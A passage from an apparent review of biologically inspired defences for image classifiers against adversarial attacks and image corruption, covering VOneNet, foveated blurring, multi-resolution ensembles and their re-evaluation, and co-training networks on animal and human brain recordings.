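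### A simulated visual cortex at the front

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) began by comparing how well each of 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 with how accurate each network remained under very weak attacks. The correlation was 0.85, and still 0.73 among the 27 networks without adversarial training. If likeness to V1 causes robustness, building V1 into a network should make it more robust.

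Their design, VOneNet, replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1 called the VOneBlock. Developers train the rest of the network on top of it in the usual way. The block begins with 512 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of one width and orientation in one small patch of the image:

$$G(x,y) \propto \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)$$

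Here $x'$ and $y'$ are positions measured along the filter's own axes, $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, $\phi$ shifts them sideways, and the two $\sigma$ values set the size of the patch. Ordinary networks learn somewhat similar filters, but the VOneBlock takes its values from published measurements of primate neurons, so its filters vary much more in size.

Half the filters then imitate V1's simple cells, which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half imitate complex cells. Each complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so its response hardly changes when a stripe in the image moves slightly.

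Finally, the block adds noise. A real neuron fires differently each time the same picture is shown, and the variance of its spike count is roughly equal to the mean. Dapello and colleagues scaled the block's activity to match V1 neurons, which fire an average of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds of viewing, and gave each unit random noise with a variance equal to its activity. For a unit with that average activity, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} \approx 0.57$, which is larger than the signal. Noise of that size hides an attacker's small change to any one unit, so later layers have to learn to rely on patterns shared by many units.

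Dapello and colleagues tested the networks with six white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. Average accuracy under these attacks was 16.4% for a standard ResNet-50 and 51.1% for VOneNet, the version with the VOneBlock. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 52.3%, but it classified only 62.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 71.7% for VOneNet and 75.6% for the standard network. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, VOneNet scored about one point higher than the standard network, and the adversarially trained network scored more than six points lower.

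The attacks, however, were very weak. The smallest pixel budget was 1/1020, a quarter of the finest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the largest was 1/255, a quarter of the ImageNet leaderboard's budget. The adversarially trained network had been trained against changes of 4/255. The attacks lowered its accuracy by only 10 points, and its low score mostly reflects its lower accuracy on unaltered images. They lowered VOneNet's accuracy by nearly 21 points, which suggests that VOneNet would be less accurate than the adversarially trained network at larger budgets.

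### How much of the gain is noise

Most of VOneNet's benefit needs both its filters and its noise. Dapello and colleagues retrained the network with one component missing at a time. Without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, so the remaining filters account for only about 4 of the 35 points that VOneNet had gained. Adding the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total gain, on a score that averages attacks and corruptions.

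The noise confuses the attacker, but it also helps during training. When the team trained a network with noise and switched the noise off for the attack and the test, over half of the gain remained, evidently because the later layers had learned to use more robust patterns.

The noise had the opposite effect on natural shift. Removing it raised accuracy by 1.5 points on corrupted images and 2.6 points on unaltered ones. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which targets common corruptions and also simulates processing before the cortex, leaves the noise out. Other components also affected the two kinds of robustness differently. Removing the filters for the finest stripes lowered VOneNet's accuracy by 3.8 points under attack but raised it by 1.9 points on corrupted images. Removing complex cells hurt only accuracy under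 attack, and removing simple cells mainly hurt accuracy on corrupted images.

It's less clear how closely the front end has to match V1. Choosing the filters' properties evenly across the biological range, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, made no measurable difference under attack and lowered scores on corrupted images by about one point. The version with noise was far more robust than the version without it, yet the two predicted V1 responses about equally well. So neural predictivity, the measure that inspired the design, barely reflects the component that mattered most. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) takes the opposite view, but it concerns common corruptions in a set of 64-pixel images. Each view may be right for the kind of robustness tested.

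The first doubts about *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* (2020) came from its NeurIPS referees. One suspected that noise protected the network against attacks and that large filters protected it against corruptions, and questioned whether either was specific to V1. Another pointed out that attackers had defeated almost all earlier defences, including noisy ones, and that the team had tested the network only against the PGD attack, with settings that might be too weak for a noisy network. This referee supported publication after the team ran more controls, but remained "somewhat skeptical".

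Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the VOneBlock in front of a small network and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 9.5%, slightly below chance, and fell to 0.9% with the noise removed. The same small network with adversarial training got 31.5%. AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet the VOneBlock network scored higher against it, at 27.6%. This suggests that AutoAttack, as they ran it, worked poorly on a network whose outputs vary from run to run. The lower figure is the relevant one, because an attacker can use whichever method works best.

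They then replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters derived from mathematics rather than measurements of animals, followed by plain Gaussian noise. This version scored 24.8% under the same PGD attack, but only 46.1% on unaltered images, compared with 58.7% for the VOneBlock. Without noise, its accuracy under attack was essentially zero. Noise may also have inflated the 24.8%. If the comparison is even roughly right, fixed filters and noise can give this kind of protection without resembling monkey neurons, beyond whatever the two sets of filters happen to share. Plain Gaussian noise gave almost no robustness inside the VOneBlock, which favours the biological version, but the amount of noise could explain that result rather than whether the noise was neuron-like.

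Hoak and colleagues had to exclude the VOne networks because AutoAttack could not run on them. They infer that earlier studies may have overestimated these networks' robustness, but they did not measure this themselves. Su and Kempe's result suggests the milder conclusion that VOneNet offers some real protection against very small perturbations but little against those of the standard size.

### Whether later layers become more human

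A front end can resemble V1 while the layers behind it go on working quite differently from a brain. Perceptual straightness offers a way to check. As a video plays, a layer's response to each frame is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and successive frames trace a path through that space. In raw pixel values the path of a natural video bends sharply. Earlier experiments found that in human perception it is straighter, which might make it easier to predict what comes next. If $x_t$ is the layer's response to frame $t$, the bend at that point is

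$$c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right), \qquad v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

and the curvature of the video is the average of these angles.

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured how curved a path video frames trace through each layer of a range of networks. In a VOneNet built on CORnet-S, the path grew straighter through the simulated V1 until the stage that adds noise. At that stage it became far more curved than in the pixels, and the later layers did not straighten it again.

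Noise accounts for part of that jump. If the network draws fresh noise for every frame, the noise bends the path sharply, and a path made only of independent noise has bends of about 120 degrees. When Harrington and colleagues set the noise to zero, the later layers bent the path less, but curvature still rose after the V1 stage. The trained layers therefore did not continue the straightening that the fixed ones had begun.

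Adversarial training, which has no basis in biology, did produce straighter paths in object classifiers, through to their final layers. The networks that perform best on common image corruptions did not straighten videos, and neither did adversarially trained networks that label every pixel of a scene, so straightness isn't a general sign of robustness. But the straightness results do count against the hope that ordinary training will make the rest of a network human-like if its first stage copies that of human vision.

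### Sharp vision only at the point of gaze

The eye also sees less than 1% of the visual field in full detail at any moment, and the rest grows blurrier and less colourful with distance from the point of gaze. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) suggests that people learn to ignore fine texture because they constantly have to recognise things without it. A network trained on images degraded in the same way might also learn to ignore the fine patterns that attackers use.

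Their method, R-Blur, changes each picture before the network sees it. It adds random noise, then makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It blurs both by an amount that depends on the distance from a chosen gaze point, with a standard deviation of up to about 11 pixels on a picture 224 pixels across. Then it mixes the copies so that colour fades with distance from the gaze point. During training, the gaze point is random. In use, a second network trained to predict where people look picks five gaze points one after another, and the classifier averages its outputs over the five views.

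Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with the VOneBlock and with adversarial training on the same kind of network. The attacks here used pixel budgets of up to 0.008, about 2/255, together with comparable limits on the L2 norm. Their ImageNet results, in per cent correct, were:

| Network | Unaltered images | Common corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 70.3 | 33.6 | 0.1 |
| With VOneBlock | 68.7 | 35.8 | 11.9 |
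| With R-Blur | 60.5 | 39.0 | 17.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 61.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

VOneNet no longer comes close to matching adversarial training at these somewhat larger attack budgets. R-Blur did better under attack than the VOneBlock, but it lost as much ordinary accuracy as adversarial training did and provided well under half the protection. Its advantage is on corrupted images, where adversarial training gained almost nothing. R-Blur might therefore be a better choice than adversarial training for a camera that has to work in bad weather and is unlikely to be attacked.

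In Shah and Raj's tests on ten kinds of object, noise again contributed most to robustness, followed by the graded blur, as measured by leaving each out of training. A uniform blur of similar strength hardly helped, so the variation in sharpness across the picture does seem to matter.

Other evidence that the blur helps doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. Randomized smoothing gives the network 100,000 noisy copies of a picture and calculates, with at least 99.9% confidence, how much the picture can change without changing the combined answer. A network trained with R-Blur but without noise kept more than half of the full version's certified accuracy under this method. This suggests that the blur is more useful on its own than VOneNet's filters, although the two measurements are too different for a direct comparison.

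Shah and Raj took sensible precautions against gradient masking. They froze the random noise during tests, tried longer attacks and averaged several gradients, and none of this changed the results much. But they chose the gaze points on the unaltered pictures and kept them fixed after the attack. A deployed system would have only the altered picture, so an attacker could try to change where it looks as well as what it sees there, and their results don't cover that kind of attack.

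### Several resolutions and a vote between layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network many versions of the same image at once, an idea based on how the eye works. The eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements, and larger ones bring an object in and out of sharp focus, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of the object.

For the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10, the defence makes copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each small copy, enlarges the copy to full size, and adds noise again:

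$$x_r = \text{enlarge}\big(\text{shrink}_r(x) + n_1\big) + n_2$$

It also randomly shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives the three colour channels from each copy as a single twelve-channel input. Any attack now has to work at several resolutions. When a picture 32 pixels across shrinks to 4 pixels across, each new pixel stands for a block of 64 old ones, so a fine pattern of lighter and darker dots largely cancels out.

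The other half of the defence uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to predict the picture's label. When they altered a picture to fool the final layer, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right label. For example, when the final layer labelled a dog as a car, activity in the middle layers still corresponded to a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected nearby layers. These results suggested combining the layers' predictions by vote.

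An ordinary average makes a poor vote, because an attacker can push one layer to an extreme score and outweigh the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this. Let $Z_{ic}$ be the score that layer $i$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class:

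$$\hat{Z}_{ic} = Z_{ic} - \max_{c'} Z_{ic'}, \qquad \tilde{Z}_{ic} = \hat{Z}_{ic} - \max_{i'} \hat{Z}_{i'c}$$

The final score for a class is its third-highest $\tilde{Z}_{ic}$ across the layers, or the median across networks when combining separate networks of equal quality. The prediction is the class with the highest final score. The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that a single very high bid doesn't set the price.

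Suppose three voters score a picture of a cat, and each gives a pair of scores for "cat" and "dog". Two voters give (5, 3) and (4, 2), but an attacker has pushed the third to (0, 12). The averages are 3 for cat and about 5.7 for dog, so the attack succeeds if the scores are averaged. The first subtraction, which removes each voter's highest score, gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−12, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing because the best score for each class is already zero. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the rule picks "cat". To beat this rule, an attacker has to move more than one voter.

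Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for random models, at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, using several resolutions alone gave about 41% accuracy, adding the vote between layers raised this to 53%, and combining three of these networks raised it to 72%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, the combination reached 48%. The best published models at the time reached 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, but both used adversarial training and the new defence did not. Adding a little adversarial training raised its accuracy to about 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 pictures, so the 72% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way.

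### The re-evaluation and its correction

A successful defence of this kind would have been very good evidence for copying biology. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used the released code to train single networks, rather than the combinations of three that produced the 72% result. Under AutoAttack, the single networks had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Before designing a stronger attack, the team asked whether AutoAttack could find this model's errors at all.

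They checked the original evaluation by replacing the network's last layer with one that guaranteed an adversarial example close to every picture. An adequate attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the original evaluation found only 60%. It missed the rest because the gradient at any one point was a poor guide to where they lay. A map of the loss around a picture showed many sharp spikes, which made the gradient unreliable.

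The spikes had two causes. First, the defence draws new noise every time it runs, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Averaging over many runs recovers the underlying slope. Second, CrossMax passes along the score of only one layer for each class, and it can switch abruptly from one layer to another. To avoid this switching, Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial examples on a copy of the network that took a plain average, then tested those examples on the real defence with CrossMax in place. Any image within the budget that the real defence mislabels counts as an error of that defence, even though the search used a different model.

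The two corrections lowered accuracy to about 28% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and further standard refinements lowered it to 11.3% and 13.8%. A separately designed attack by other members of the team lowered it to 13.8% and 15.9%, which makes a fluke unlikely, although each figure rests on 100 test pictures. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The result also casts doubt on earlier comparisons by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, which used stock attacks, because a rule that hides errors from stock attacks would pass them too. They had found that using both subtractions in CrossMax, in the right order, raised the accuracy of ten combined networks from 4% to 22% at a budget of 4/255. They took a similar result for the full defence as a sign that it was probably not masking gradients.

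An earlier version of the critique, by four members of the team, reported robustness close to zero because of an error in the attack code. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), Fort reports that he could not reproduce this result and traced it to that error. The attack ran in rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the picture it started from. But every round after the first started from the already altered picture, so the total change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Changes that large are plainly visible and can hide the original picture. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and thanked Fort for finding it in a corrected version, which is the source of the figures of about 11% and 14%. In that version, a separate program checks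 the saved altered images against the limit.

Both sides now agree that the defence has some robustness, but they disagree about how much and what it means. Zhang and colleagues say the original claim was far too high and the defence offers only slight protection against worst-case changes, though they still think using several resolutions is valuable for generating and visualising images. In a note responding to the first version of their critique, not the corrected figures, Fort calls the robustness "non-trivial". He reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own correctly bounded attack, using a stronger model that combines all 54 layers. The difference in models could explain much of the gap between 14% and 20%. Both figures are well below the 42.7% that adversarial training had already reached.

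Fort also questions what counts as an error. At a lecture he showed the audience two pictures that had fooled the defence within the budget, a house altered towards "road" and a sea altered towards "mountain". Given a short list of labels, most people chose the attacker's label. He argues that if an attack really changes a picture's meaning, the network's new answer should not count as an error. This is a fair objection to the 8/255 budget on tiny pictures, and it agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that people would get about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong. But allowing for about 10% would do little to close the gap between 11% and 62%, and two pictures shown with a short list of labels can't establish a larger allowance.

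### Why meaningful-looking attacks don't prove robustness

Apart from its score, the defence convinced many people because of the images it could be used to generate. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and changed it without limit until the network classified it as a cat, the image had recognisable features of a cat. With an ordinary network, the result usually looks like coloured static. Researchers say that a model has perceptually aligned gradients when the changes that most affect its output look meaningful to people. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which states that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful.

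Meaningful gradients don't imply that a model is robust, though there was some basis for thinking so. Robust models, such as adversarially trained networks, often have them, and an attack that can draw a cat from nothing seems to have no trouble following the gradient. But Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients and turned out to have low robustness.

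The linear model from the previous section, with its weights of 0.001 and −0.001, shows that a model's gradients can look meaningful even when the model is easy to fool. Changing every pixel value by 1/255 in the worst direction moved its score by 0.59. If the plus and minus signs are rearranged to form a drawing of a cat when displayed as an image, the model's gradient is that drawing for every input, and any attack towards "cat" consists of adding it. The worst-case shift is still 0.59, because it depends only on the sizes of the weights and not on how they are arranged. An attacker can therefore change the model's answer by adding a cat far too faint for anyone to see. This is an ordinary adversarial example, although it looks meaningful when magnified.

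The recognisable cat may owe as much to the way the search combines coarse and fine patterns as to anything the classifier has learned about cats. The defence's input contains copies of the picture at four resolutions, so the gradient with respect to the original picture is a sum of coarse and fine patterns, which tends to look more like a natural image than pixel-by-pixel static does. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable images from standard pretrained networks with no special protection when they built the changes as a sum over several resolutions.

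Drawing an object on a blank image also tests large changes, while robustness concerns every possible change up to a small size limit. Following the gradient a long way can work well even if the loss is jagged close to a real photograph, where AutoAttack got stuck. When Zhang and colleagues magnified the small changes that defeated the defence, some looked meaningful, such as dog-like features added to a cat, but others did not look like anything.

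## Training networks on brain recordings

Designers can build in only the parts of vision that they understand well enough to specify, which so far means mostly the eye and V1. Nobody yet knows in enough detail how later stages turn those signals into a recognised object. But neuroscientists can record activity at those stages while an animal or a person looks at pictures, and a network can learn to reproduce the recordings even if nobody can explain them. If that activity reflects some of what makes primate vision robust, the network might learn it too.

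### Adding brain data to the loss

Ordinary training pushes down a single number, the loss for the task. Neural regularisation, also called neural co-training or neural guidance, adds a second:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{brain}}$$

The brain term is large when activity inside the network differs from the recorded activity, and $\alpha$ sets how much that difference counts. When $\alpha$ is zero, the brain term has no effect and training is ordinary. When $\alpha$ is very large, the network learns to match the brain recordings but learns little from the labels.

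Researchers define the brain term in two main ways. Some add a second output to the network that predicts the recorded brain response to each picture, and penalise its errors. Others train the network to respond similarly to pictures that produce similar brain activity. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, argue that matching similarities is the stricter method. A second output has its own adjustable weights, which can hide differences between the network and the brain, as they can in tests of neural predictivity.

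Brain recordings are noisy and cover few pictures, so most teams train a separate network to predict the brain's responses and use its predictions as training targets for the classifier. The classifier then learns from predicted responses rather than recorded ones, which makes it harder to tell where any robustness comes from.

### Mice, monkeys and the first controls

Li and colleagues recorded from V1 in mice, about 8,000 cells at a time, while the animals looked at 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. They chose mice because genetic tools make recordings on this scale possible, not because mice see especially well. For each pair of pictures $i$ and $j$, they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and trained a ResNet-18 to give the same similarities:

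$$L_{\text{brain}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S_{ij}^{\text{network}}\right) - \operatorname{arctanh}\left(S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}}\right)\right]^2$$

The arctanh function stretches the two ends of the scale, so a mismatch between very similar pictures counts for more. Nobody knows which layer of a network corresponds to V1, so the team selected among five during training, usually ending up with a single early layer. They tried values of $\alpha$ up to 32, found that robustness to random noise rose with $\alpha$, and used 20 for their main results.

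The network learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures at the same time. Under the heaviest random noise, it classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. To test adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool the network on each of 1,000 pictures and reported the median size. They also trained networks with two substitutes for the mouse data. One was the same table of similarities with its entries shuffled. The other came from an ordinary image classifier, VGG-19, using a layer that other researchers had found to resemble V1.

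| Source of the brain term | Largest pixel change needed, in steps of 1/255 | L2 norm needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 features | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse data | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Shuffled data, which contain no information about how mice see any particular picture, produced about half of the gain. The content of the recordings seems to account for the other half. But the whole gain is less than a quarter of one brightness step, and even the best of these networks fails on changes too small for an ordinary image file to record. Li and colleagues report a corresponding figure of 0.029 for adversarial training, or about 7.4 steps, which is more than eight times the best network's figure. They reply that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, whereas their method helped on several measures. That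 is an advantage, but a small one if the protection is this weak.

The result also depended on the predictor. When the team used the raw recordings as targets, the large gain under random noise disappeared. They attribute this to the variability of neurons, which is plausible because similarities calculated from single viewings had a correlation of only 0.39 with averages over repeated viewings, compared with 0.73 for the predictor's estimates. The predictor, itself a network, may also have contributed something that didn't come from the mice. The poor result with VGG-19 features is evidence against this, since it shows that imitating just any network doesn't help as much.

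Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used animals whose vision is closer to ours. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques while showing them about 24,000 photographs for 120 milliseconds each. They trained a predictor on the recordings and used it to estimate V1's response to all 100,000 training pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. They then trained a VGG-19 network to classify these pictures and to predict the estimated responses from one of its early layers. They chose that layer because earlier work had found that it predicted V1 best.

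Instead of setting $\alpha$ by hand, they let training find the balance by minimising

$$\frac{L_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{L_{\text{brain}}}{2\sigma_2^2} + \log \sigma_1 + \log \sigma_2$$

Raising either $\sigma$ reduces the weight of its loss but increases the logarithm of that $\sigma$. For given losses, the sum is lowest when each weighted loss equals one half, so the two tasks count equally. This weighting is neutral, but it may not be the best for robustness.

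Safarani and colleagues tested natural shift, using 14 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, but not adversarial attacks. Training on monkey data improved accuracy on nine of the 14, all of them noise, blur or digital distortions, but not on weather effects. Training on shuffled responses gave no benefit. Across repeated trainings with different settings, networks that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after controlling for their accuracy on clean pictures. This relationship almost vanished with shuffled data. The gains on common corruptions therefore came mostly from the content of the recordings.

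In another experiment, they trained the early layers of a network on corrupted pictures, added an output fitted to predict V1 responses, and used its predictions for clean pictures as targets for a new network. In most cases the new network became nearly as robust as the first, although it was never trained on corrupted pictures. This shows that responses to clean pictures can transfer robustness, but the robustness can come from the model that predicted the responses as well as from the monkey. Shuffling can't separate the two sources because it removes both.

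In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained networks to match the similarity structure of recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway. They used a similarity measure closely related to the one in the mouse study. The networks became more robust to white-box attacks, and their errors became more like people's.

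There may be a limit to how robust a network can become by training on recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, since Guo and colleagues found in 2022 that individual IT sites were no more robust than units in adversarially trained networks. Similarity structure may still be a better target than single neurons, because it depends on the joint responses of many neurons.

### Successive regions of the human brain

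Researchers can use brain scans to test whether recordings from some parts of the human visual system are better for training networks than recordings from others. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. Their data came from the public Natural Scenes Dataset, and their main results rest on one participant who had looked at 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times.

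The team trained one predictor for each of seven brain regions, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), near the far end of the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition. For each predictor, they trained a separate ResNet-18 to classify 50 ImageNet categories and, through a second output after the last convolutional layers, to reproduce the predicted brain responses. They tuned $\alpha$ so that the network did reasonably well on both tasks, and removed the second output before testing.

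Networks guided by later regions of the visual pathway were more robust to PGD attacks. Guidance from V1 and V2 improved robustness somewhat over unguided networks, V4 improved it more, three later regions improved it further, and TO improved it the most. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and similar with data from three more participants. It also held on the small images of CIFAR-100, though the gains were smaller.

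Shao and colleagues first reported each network's accuracy under attack as a share of its accuracy on clean pictures. This can mislead, because a network that gets 60% right on clean pictures and 30% under attack scores 50%, while one that gets 75% and 30% scores only 40%, although both get the same share of pictures right under attack. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead reports plain accuracy averaged over attack budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, and the guided networks still did better, in much the same order. The paper does not compare them with adversarially trained networks at any of those budgets.

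Three controls tested whether the brain data caused the gain in robustness. One took its targets from an untrained predictor with random weights. The other two used the V1 or TO predictor's response to a different picture from the one the network was classifying. None of them improved robustness much over an unguided network. But the mismatched controls may be weaker than they look. If the wrong picture changes every time, the network has nothing consistent to learn and can do no better than predict an average response, so the extra term hardly affects it. The mouse study shuffled its table once, which gave the network a fixed, meaningless pattern to fit, and there the shuffled data helped. The random predictor is the better control here because its targets depend consistently on the picture.

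The order of the regions is hard to interpret. TO came first, which is surprising because it is known mainly for its sensitivity to motion and the task was to recognise still photographs. TO also gave the cleanest signal and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that better data, rather than a more robust representation, could explain its lead.

None of the teams designed an attack against its own method. This is less worrying than it was for VOneNet or the multi-resolution defence, because the finished network is an ordinary classifier with no added noise or abrupt switching between layers. AutoAttack should work about as well on it as on any other classifier. The gains are probably real, though a stronger attack might still reduce them.

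### What guided networks learn

One explanation for the gains is that brain data make a network rely less on fine detail, where attackers hide their patterns, and more on coarse structure. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2026 by attacking the guided networks at 4/255 and measuring how much of each successful perturbation consisted of coarse or fine patterns. They assumed that an attacker limited to small changes would concentrate them where the network is most sensitive.

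Attacks on the more robust networks contained more very coarse patterns and fewer very fine ones. They also contained more patterns from a middle band, 28 to 56 cycles across the picture, which other researchers had identified as the band people need to recognise objects. The rank correlation between robustness and the change in this middle band was 0.98. But it covers only about ten networks, most of which were already ordered along the ventral stream, so almost anything that changes steadily along the stream would give a high correlation.

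The team therefore trained new networks to favour each band. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the arrangement of all patterns outside the chosen band but kept their overall strength the same. Networks became less robust when trained to favour the middle band, either alone or together with the coarse band. Favouring the coarse band alone made them slightly more robust. In a comparison with closely matched training, the best coarse-pattern network had shifted up to four times as far towards coarse patterns as the brain-guided networks. It was only as robust, however, as the network guided by the lateral occipital region, one of the intermediate regions. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), a conference summary of the work, however, reports no gain in any condition.

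So a preference for coarse detail is at most a small part of what guided networks gain from brain data. Safarani and colleagues had reached a compatible conclusion about monkey V1, that a change in frequency sensitivity could not fully explain what their network had learned to emphasise. The fMRI group now suspects that geometry matters most, meaning how compactly the network groups pictures of one kind of object and how cleanly it separates them from others. They report that imposing only the coarse geometry of the brain's responses reproduces the pattern of gains. If that holds up, the recordings may be more useful for discovering a training rule than as training data, and engineers could apply the rule without collecting more recordings.

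### When shuffled recordings help too

Scanners are expensive, and electrodes in the cortex require surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, is far cheaper but locates brain activity less precisely. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used public EEG recordings from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object, four times each. The researchers trained 24 variants of ResNet-50 to name the object and predict the signal at 17 electrodes over one second, starting shortly before the picture appeared. They balanced the two losses with the same kind of learned weighting as in the monkey V1 study. They trained each variant separately for each person, from three random starts, which produced 720 networks.

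The gains were small but appeared in every variant described. The variant reported as most robust gained 8.0 percentage points under PGD with an L2 limit, 4.4 under PGD with a pixel limit, and 7.6 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, averaged over the stronger settings of each attack. Another variant gained less than two points under each attack. Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. This correlation was strongest for the signal about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, and for electrodes somewhat further along the visual system than the ones the networks predicted best.

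Most of the budgets were also small. Of the 16 pixel budgets the team lists, 14 were below 1/255. The L2 budgets went up to 1.0 for PGD, which the team describes as high, and 3.0 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Spread evenly over a picture of this size, an L2 budget of 1.0 changes each colour value by about two thirds of a brightness step, and 3.0 by about two steps. As a very rough comparison, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by about 43 points in Shah and Raj's ImageNet tests, which used pixel budgets of up to about 2/255.

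The controls are the most informative part of the study. Networks trained on shuffled EEG or random numbers also became more robust, though less so than those trained on real EEG. Guo and colleagues note that earlier studies had found the same thing, and they ask which statistical properties of the signal might be responsible. A simpler possibility is that any demanding second task keeps a network from relying too heavily on faint patterns that happen to predict the labels. The extra benefit of real EEG suggests that its content matters somewhat, but it accounts for only part of a gain that was already small.

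There is also evidence that networks can benefit from imitating a property of the brain without training on recordings. Guo and colleagues recount that other researchers had found that each successive dimension of activity in the visual cortex of mice contributes less, according to a power law. A second team imposed this rule on small networks and reported greater robustness to PGD attacks. This fits the idea that part of the benefit comes from general statistics of neural activity rather than the brain's response to particular pictures.

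### From small classifiers to foundation models

These networks are all small by current standards, and each does one narrow task. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes using brain data to train foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and image generators. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, notes that developers train these systems on what people write, say and label. All of that comes from brain activity, but much brain activity never shows in behaviour. A recording might reveal how confident someone was in an answer, or which alternatives they considered and rejected.

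His first method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Donoso would also record the raters' brains and add a term for the activity of regions involved in judging value:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) + \alpha \, B(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

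Here $r$ is the predicted rating of answer $y$ to request $x$, and $B$ is the signal from the brain. The last term keeps the model $\pi$ close to its earlier version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training raises $J$, so answers that produce a strong value signal become more likely. The second method applies the same idea to reasoning. People in a scanner would follow a model's reasoning, and training would penalise steps that produce brain activity associated with unreliable thinking.

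Donoso proposes a framework but reports no experiments of his own. He cites a 2026 study that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation. He acknowledges that recordings are noisy and differ from person to person, and that activity in a region doesn't reliably reveal what the person is thinking, because each region takes part in many processes. EEG would add little to the cost of a rating session, but fMRI requires raters to lie still in a scanner. Nobody knows how much data a large model would need, or whether it would only learn the quirks of a few volunteers. Brain data also raise questions of consent that ratings don't, since people can't choose their neural responses the way they choose their ratings.

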